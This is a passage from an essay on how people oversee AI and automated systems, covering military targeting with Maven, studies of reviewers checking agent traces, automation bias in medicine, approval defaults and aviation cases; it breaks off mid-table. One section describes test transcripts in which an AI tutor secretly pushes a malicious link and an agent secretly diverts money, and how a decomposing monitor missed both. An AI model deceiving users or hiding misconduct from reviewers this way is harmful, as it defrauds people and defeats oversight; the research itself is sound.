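The volume can also rise suddenly when software speeds up the work before the review. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data company Palantir, to combine satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports and present possible targets for approval. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. After about a month, the total was 11,000 according to the Trump administration (reported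 by Democracy Now!) and 13,000 according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long an officer had to review each one, because officers can work in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Fifty officers working around the clock, for example, would have had 72 minutes per target. It is unclear how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and cites analysts who fear that shrinking review times lead to errors. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

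The worst known error came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg report, investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. This finding is weaker than the headline suggests, since AI is one of four factors.

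The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and had not released the findings by late November. Both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Al-Monitor (2026) covered it in April. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has praised the system in general terms. Rudaw quotes him calling it "revolutionary" that officers can go from identifying a target to acting on it in one system.

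How the school became a target is also unproven. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays media reports that a US database still listed the building as a military site years after it had become a school, and that Maven took over the entry without anyone verifying it. If so, more time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check a source other than the database, such as a recent photograph of the building.

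## What the reviewer sees: summaries, explanations and the AI's own verdict

Many people who check an AI agent's work are like an officer who has only the database entry. They learn most of what they know about a task from the agent's trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots it shows the user. Salerno and colleagues found that developers understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as logs, changed files and written reasoning, and are less sure what happens out of their view.

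A reviewer who reads only the agent's account can check whether the steps fit together, match the request and agree with common knowledge. These checks test whether the account is plausible, but a false account can be just as plausible as a true one if the agent missed its own mistake or recorded something that didn't happen.

Bayes' rule shows how little a clean account can be worth. Suppose that 10% of an agent's results are wrong, and that the agent reports success for 99% of its right results and 90% of its wrong ones. Then:

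chance that a result is wrong after a report of success = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 9.2%

Reading the report lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 9.2%. Suppose the reviewer opens the file or website instead, and 99% of right results but only 20% of wrong ones pass this check. A result that passes then has only a 2.2% chance of being wrong. Reading the report more slowly would not achieve this, because reports of right and wrong results look nearly the same.

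### Three studies of agent traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

Participants in the first study had the agent do three tasks at the same time: order a Hawaiian pizza, collect tuna appetizer recipes, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The trace showed a plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

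Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

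Some problems were not obvious in the trace. For example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the ticket price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. "Flowchart" showed the agent's actions as a sequence of boxes. "Citation" gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. "Specification" listed the answer's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers and could open the full trace at any time.

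| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

Specification did best, and people using it still accepted every right answer, so it didn't make them suspicious of everything. But each display came with different tasks, and Specification's may have been easier. People using it also spent over two minutes longer on each answer.

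Participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible order of steps but not whether the agent carried out each step properly. Yet participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. They went back to the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation.

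The final design therefore linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
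| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They still caught 54% of the errors. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, and people who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. With 12 participants, the difference in speed could easily be due to chance, and the difference in confidence was barely statistically significant.

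The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. Such a mark makes the agent's account more convincing without adding evidence for it. It would be more useful if it came from a separate check, such as a program that reopened the aquarium's price page.

A better display may also help more than the experiment showed. Participants could use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

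The list of assumptions seems the most promising part of the design, since it shows choices that a reader of the steps would probably overlook. In one task, it showed that the agent had picked the most common breed of dog when others were possible. But the researchers wrote these lists by hand. An agent writing its own list could include only the assumptions it recognized, and it may miss the worst ones.

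### Developers' shortcuts

Developers who use agents every day don't usually read whole traces either. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they relied on four shortcuts to review the finished work.

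Some developers took the agent's plan as a record of its work, the habit Mitchell and colleagues mention. One looked at the plan and the final result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and files for anything odd, and they trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Even after reading every line, someone that new to a language can probably judge little beyond how the code looks.

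Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more work than anyone could read. Some of the shortcuts are sensible; running a test, for example, is better than reading a summary because it shows what the code does. But a test covers only the cases someone thought of, and the agent often writes the tests too. One developer said that a person should take full responsibility for the test cases, and then nobody would need to read the code.

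Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their answers matched. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they mostly make the same mistakes, both could be wrong nearly 10% of the time, and their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond a single agent's answer.

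*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how code that passes its tests can reassure people too much. In the experiment, 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. In one of these, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

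Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They usually thought the code was fine in the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

The trouble wasn't that they had made no effort to check:

| What participants did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
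| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after recognizing it this way | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. Neither would necessarily reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Asking the agent to check its code also gives the reviewer another account from the same agent that made the mistake.

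Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. Their checks beyond the required tests exposed the defect more often, and they recognized it more often, though they were no more likely to run such checks. The feedback and practice with the tasks may both have helped.

Some defects were much easier to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to defects in general. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants, like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, had more reason to be suspicious than most developers do.

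### When the AI's answer comes first

In addition to a summary or explanation, many systems display the AI's conclusion, such as "normal" or "safe", beside the case. The clearest experiments on how this affects reviewers come from radiology, because researchers can attach a wrong label to an image whose correct diagnosis they know.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the images showed lung cancer. In the first session, the radiologists worked alone. In the others, each image came with a label, "normal" or "abnormal", that the radiologists believed came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

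Four of the wrong labels marked a cancer as normal. The five radiologists in the analysis missed 2.7% of these cancers when working alone and 33.0% when shown the label. They could evidently see the tumors, since they had found nearly all of them without help, but the label changed how they interpreted the images. For eight healthy patients labeled "abnormal", the rate at which they recommended an unnecessary scan rose from 51.4% to 86.0%.

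In one session, the radiologists were told that the hospital would not save the AI's label in the patient's file. They followed wrong "abnormal" labels slightly less often in that session, 80.5% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to disagree with an AI when their disagreement will be on record.

In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area on every image labeled abnormal, and the miss rate fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. The missed cancers had no box, because their images were labeled "normal". The researchers' explanation is that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these. But the radiologists had already seen every image three times, which could also explain the improvement. And with five radiologists and four cancers, there were only 20 readings per session, so the difference amounts to two or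 three readings.

Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
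|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Even so, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers, this doesn't prove that experts are immune, but someone with a firm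 judgment of their own can compare it with the AI's, which the developer who was new to Go could not do.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on 122 hard questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The questions included logic puzzles, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Some participants answered alone, and others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

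| | Questions the model got right (46) | Questions the model got wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with the model's suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Share of answers that adopted a suggestion | 77% | 61% |

The suggestions clearly helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, people scored slightly higher with suggestions, but the difference could be due to chance. Overall, people with suggestions scored 38.3%, only slightly higher than the 37.7% the model scored alone.

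Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it is milder than what happened to the radiologists. On questions the model got wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes correct. Those who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Wrong suggestions didn't make people less accurate than they were alone, because alone they were already wrong about four times in five. The result is still poor for oversight, since the 76 questions the model got wrong are the ones that need a reviewer.

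One remedy is to withhold the AI's answer until reviewers have given their own. Another is to show them something other than an answer.

### Verdicts, confidence, explanations and evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared several of these alternatives. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotes, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

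The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60.5% of these, while people working alone averaged 69.3%. Nine groups of about 70 people each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output, and a tenth saw none of it. The main results were:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
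| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

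Only the display with search results and quotes clearly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right, but they went along with it when it was wrong. The reasoning seems to have made the verdict more persuasive without making it easier to check. People did about as well with two opposing arguments as they did alone, and they may have ignored both arguments.

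This fits the distinction between source material and an AI's account of it. The quotes came word for word from web pages, so people could weigh them independently of the AI's conclusion. Even when the verdict was wrong, the quotes may have been sound and the AI may have misinterpreted them. But the AI still chose which quotes to show. An AI trying to mislead its reviewers could choose them selectively, and the experiment didn't test that.

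The advantage of quotes is also less certain than the table may suggest. If none of the nine displays had any effect, and the nine tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A display listed as "no clear change" could still be harmful. When the AI was wrong, reviewers were somewhat less accurate after seeing a verdict on its own, though the drop could be due to chance.

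The benefit did not last either. Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of people, who had become more practiced. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes no longer helped with the hard sentences, and the display with the reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than they were alone. A company that tests a display on new reviewers therefore needs to test it again once they have experience.

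Overall accuracy is also a misleading way to choose a display when errors are rare. Like the approval rate, it then depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats sound items. Take an invented example in which an AI labels 1,000 actions "safe" and is wrong about 20 of them:

| | Reviewer doesn't see the label | Reviewer sees the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions approved (of 980) | 931 | 970 |
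| Harmful actions refused (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 97.6% |

Showing the label raises overall accuracy by more than three percentage points but halves the catch rate, so reviewers let through 14 harmful actions instead of eight. A designer has to measure accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets wrong to notice the drop in catches.

A confidence score can help reviewers decide when to be careful only if it is lower when the AI is wrong than when it is right. A score can be accurate on average without meeting this condition. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, reviewers can't use the score to identify which answers to doubt.

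Xu and colleagues found something similar when GPT-5-mini judged whether AI assistants were behaving deceptively. Its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The DeepMind fact-checker's scores did this much better, but adding them to a verdict didn't stop people from accepting wrong verdicts, even though the hard sentences were, by design, the ones with low scores.

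Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work. GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person, and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on questions that required several separate facts, but the method failed on every transcript in the test that involved possible deception.

In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model wrote and answered 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None was about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious, so a person could have confirmed every answer without learning about the transfer.

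People who read the full tutoring conversations had judged 57% of them correctly, compared with none under this method, though the test included at most ten such conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the full conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted. They have not tested this, and reviewers might pay less attention to passages the AI failed to highlight.

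## Default answers and the effort of refusing

An AI's verdict can persuade a reviewer to agree, but the controls beside it can also produce agreement by making "yes" less work than "no". The default is whatever happens if the reviewer does nothing or takes the easiest step.

The simplest default answer is a preselected button. If the cursor already rests on "Approve", pressing Enter accepts the action, while refusing takes at least one more movement. If the action goes ahead when a countdown ends, the reviewer can accept it without pressing anything. When an AI drafts a reply to a patient's message, the doctor can send it with one click, but correcting it means finding the error and rewriting the text around it. An employer can also create a default without changing the buttons, by requiring a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals.

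Only the countdown lets an action through when no reviewer is present. In the other cases a person still has to act, and the log records their approval the same way whether or not they checked the action carefully.

### What it costs to say no

A simple model shows how a small amount of extra work can change a reviewer's behavior. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *L* the loss that the reviewer would personally bear if a wrong item went through, *K* the cost of checking an item and *R* the cost of refusing it. Suppose for now that a check always reveals whether the item is wrong. A reviewer who approves without looking can expect to lose *pL*. A reviewer who looks pays *K* every time, and pays *R* only when the item turns out to be wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

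*pL* > *K* + *pR*

A hypothetical clerk approves payments that software recommends. One payment in 20 is wrong, and each wrong payment that goes through takes the clerk ten minutes to fix later. Checking a payment takes 20 seconds, and refusing it takes 30. The clerk's employer then adds a box in which the clerk must explain each refusal, which takes another four minutes.

| | No reason required | Reason required for refusals |
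|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing, *R* | 30 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Expected loss from approving unread, *pL* | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Expected cost of checking and refusing, *K* + *pR* | 21.5 seconds | 33.5 seconds |
| Cheaper choice | Check | Approve unread |

The box would appear for only one payment in 20, but it makes approving unread the cheaper choice for all of them.

It also affects a clerk who looks but is still unsure. Refusing is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than *R*, where *q* is the clerk's estimate of the chance that the payment is wrong. A 5% chance is enough without the box, but with it the chance must be at least 45%. The box gives the clerk a higher criterion, *c*, and leaves sensitivity, *d′*, the same, as happened with Ana, the invented reviewer who got used to everything being fine.

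The model helps explain why competent people approve things they haven't read, though nobody does this arithmetic at a desk. *L* should include conscience and professional pride as well as repair work, but it covers only the reviewer's own loss, which may be a small part of the total harm. If a wrong payment leaves a family without rent money, the clerk bears very little of that harm. In the model, the reason box matters less when errors are very rare. At one error in 1,000, four minutes of typing adds only a quarter of a second to the expected time spent checking. But the clerk has already stopped checking at that error rate, because 20 seconds of work would avert an expected loss of only 0.6 seconds.

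Refusing can also be hard because people don't know how to do it. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot had accidentally switched on a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to continue the landing with the flight controls while the autopilot kept trimming the nose upward. On most machines, pushing against the automation is the natural way to refuse it, but this did not override the A300's autopilot at that time. The pilots needed to disconnect the autopilot but did not realize it. The aircraft pitched up until it stalled, and 264 people died.

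### Consent compared with exception

The engineer Thomas Sheridan listed ten levels of automation, from a machine that offers no help to one that acts without any input from its supervisor. Level five is management by consent, and level six is a form of management by exception in which the supervisor has a limited time to veto a suggestion before the machine carries it out.

Consent protects people only if they understand what they are consenting to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to reject or interrupt the automation's proposed action. Either the controller's instruction contained incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry out an acceptable instruction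 in an unsuitable way.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially when they were short of time, and so let the automation proceed. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss these faults when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's own paper offers a likely reason. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular ones to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect, which can't reveal an extra action they had no reason to look for. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for a descent when the pilot changes the landing runway, since the old restrictions may no longer apply. The pilot approves a new runway, confirms that it appears, and doesn't notice that the restrictions are gone.

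Reviewers can also miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

Approval prompts for AI agents can also leave out side effects, as the one for `npm test` does. If Olson and Sarter's result carries over, a prompt should list everything an action will change, with the less obvious effects first, since the reviewer already knows about the obvious one. But an agent can't always predict these effects. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it shows that consent can fail but not that a veto would have worked better.

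There is good reason to doubt that a veto would. In the 1990s, planners proposed a system called free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their distance from other aircraft, while air traffic controllers stepped in only in exceptional situations. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested the idea before anyone had built it. They taught working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers the proposed rules and asked them to resolve imagined incidents together, such as a radio failure, a line of thunderstorms or a loss of cabin pressure.

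The controllers had no good moment to step in. Early on, they had little evidence of trouble, so they would have struggled to justify an intervention that slowed traffic, and taking control of aircraft also added to their workload. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. Software that prompted them to intervene didn't remove the dilemma, because someone had to set its threshold in advance, and the prompt typically came too early or too late.

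Part of the difficulty is that the controller must judge whether a problem is already being handled, as well as spot it. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, in which the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, in which the people or machines in charge aren't handling the anomaly well. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but if both crews have seen each other and are turning away, the controller should leave them alone. Software can measure the distance between aircraft much more easily than it can judge whether the crews are handling the situation.

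Dekker and Woods also describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automation was doing. They didn't know whether the machine was already correcting a fault, or whether their own correction would interfere, so they often let problems grow. A developer who watches a coding agent break a test has the same uncertainty, because the agent may be about to fix it. But the developer can usually pause the agent to think with little disruption, which a controller can't do with an aircraft in mid-air, so early intervention should be easier to justify.

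A veto is least useful when the operator has little time to use it. The Patriot air-defense system has an automatic mode in which it fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

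The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. The board thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, when most objects on the screen are hostile. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate could produce as many false threats as real ones.

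The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown described a crew that decided to fire, so the case only partly fits the common view of these deaths as a failure of veto control. But the crew had a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming toward them, and had learned to rely on the system that identified it. Under those conditions, requiring their consent probably gave them little more control than a veto would have.

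### Drafts ready to send

A reviewer who is given a draft can accept its answer with almost no effort. Many US hospitals now use language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages, and in a 2025 simulation Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

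Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how widely the errors varied. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 doctors caught that error. Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

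The one-click "send" can't be the whole explanation. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four of the 20 doctors edited the draft but left the error in. They may have improved the tone or added a detail while accepting the draft's account of what was wrong with the patient, much as the radiologists accepted a wrong label on an image they could read correctly on their own.

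The simulation also had no group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. A hurried doctor working without a draft might still have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach virus, but probably wouldn't have invented outdated vaccine advice.

In real clinics, doctors are much less inclined to accept what the AI offers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In the three that examined live use, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts, and in one of these they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar rate of 19.4% among 75 staff at a large health system in New York City.

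The difference probably comes from what doctors could do instead of using the draft. In the simulation, doctors were asked to review and edit drafts, so every reply started from one. In ordinary use, clinicians can ignore the draft and write their own reply, so refusing a whole draft takes little effort. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), however, describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own. A doctor who spots a serious fault in a draft may therefore do best to discard it.

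A low rate of use doesn't mean that clinicians catch most of the errors. They may discard drafts for their tone or length and still miss a clinical mistake in one they like. To find out how many errors they catch, someone would have to examine the drafts they sent, as Biro and colleagues did in the simulation.

Drafts that nobody uses also take time to read. The New York system produced one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. In one of the live studies Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, wrote longer replies and saved no time replying. Producing a draft only when a clinician asks for one would avoid the extra reading. It would also remove the default, because the clinician would have to decide that a reply was needed before seeing the AI's draft.

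### Reasons for rejection at the Home Office

The UK's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration officials should do next in a migrant's case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Its October 2024 report, *Automating the hostile environment*, says that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argued that these rules, combined with heavy backlogs and targets, push officials to accept recommendations without examining them.

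The Home Office's side appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), in which the UK's information regulator ruled on how much of the material the department could withhold. The department said that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in a separate casework system. The department also said the tool "is not trained", meaning that it applies rules staff have written and has not learned from past cases.

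None of these statements contradicts the report about written reasons, which rests on Privacy International's reading of the documents. The regulator accepted the department's description of the tool, but the dispute was about secrecy, so the ruling does not show that officials review recommendations well.

It is much less certain whether the rule leads officials to accept bad advice. In the model above, the official is the clerk with the reason box. If a recommendation is wrong, the migrant bears most of the loss, so the official's own *L* may be small and a few minutes of typing could easily outweigh it. But if an official who accepts must also enter the action in the casework system, accepting may take more work than rejecting. That second step also gives someone another opportunity to notice a mistake. One can't say which answer is easier without knowing how long each takes.

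The longer period for changing a rejection is harder to defend. If taking enforcement action against the wrong person is the more serious mistake, officials should have more time to reconsider an acceptance than a rejection.

The department sensibly wants explanations for rejections, since they could help it find which of its rules produce bad recommendations. It could collect them with less effort from the official, for example by offering a short list of common reasons. It could also ask for an explanation on a random tenth of all decisions, including acceptances, so that officials couldn't avoid typing by choosing one answer over the other.

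The Home Office checks a random sample of the tool's data and rules once a year, but this doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations officials catch. Two years after Privacy International's report, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), written for the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among the AI systems that the immigration authorities are testing or using, and calls it opaque.

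### When a default helps

Defaults are useful when the easy answer is also the right one for almost everyone. Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, changed its prescribing software so that patients would get the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box to request the brand. Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share of prescriptions for generics rose from about 75% to about 98%. A generic has the same active ingredient and usually costs less, so a doctor who accepted it without thinking rarely harmed anyone.

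The right answer is less clear when the default is a number. In two emergency departments, software began to suggest ten tablets for opioid prescriptions, where doctors had typed in the quantity themselves. Delgado and colleagues found in 2018 that the share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets rose from 21% to 43%. The default helps a patient who would otherwise have gone home with 20 tablets and an unnecessary risk of addiction. But a doctor who would have prescribed six may also leave it at ten.

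Some defaults cause mistakes. In 2013, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, analyzed 324 reports involving default values in hospital software. About 200 concerned medication or other care given at the wrong time, and 71 concerned wrong doses. Almost none of the incidents caused harm. In a typical timing error, the software fills in a standard time for the next dose, and the clinician doesn't change it for a patient who needs the drug sooner.

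All of these defaults change what people choose without making them pay more attention. The rise from 75% to 98% shows how readily doctors follow a prescribing default, and they would probably have followed a harmful one nearly as readily. A default therefore can't replace a reviewer whose job is to find the unusual case, but it can make inattention less dangerous if the designer picks the answer that does the least damage when accepted unchecked.

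For an AI agent's action, that choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake to everyone affected, including people other than the reviewer. Let *M* be the total harm if a wrong action runs, and *D* the cost of holding up a sound one. When nobody has answered, letting the action run is the better default if:

*pM* < (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose that 1% of a certain kind of action is wrong and that waiting for an answer wastes 15 minutes. Silence should count as approval only if a mistake would waste less than 99 × 15 minutes, or about 25 hours, of work. Editing a file with a saved earlier version easily meets this condition. Deleting a customer database doesn't, so a countdown for that action should end in refusal.

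If the agent asks in the evening and the developer answers eight hours later, *D* is 32 times larger, and the formula favors letting the action run unless a mistake would set the work back by about 20 working weeks. This is one reason people who leave agents working overnight are tempted to turn approval prompts off. But all eight hours are lost only if the agent stops completely. An agent that sets the risky action aside and continues with other tasks loses much less time, so waiting for consent is worthwhile for many more actions.

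## Extra steps before approval

To make people look at an action before they consent to it, some interfaces demand an extra step before they accept a yes. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, trace the idea to medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick first judgment at the moment of decision. Five versions are common:

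| Extra step | Mental step it should force | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Judging the case from the evidence | The reviewer enters a guess, then switches to the AI's answer |
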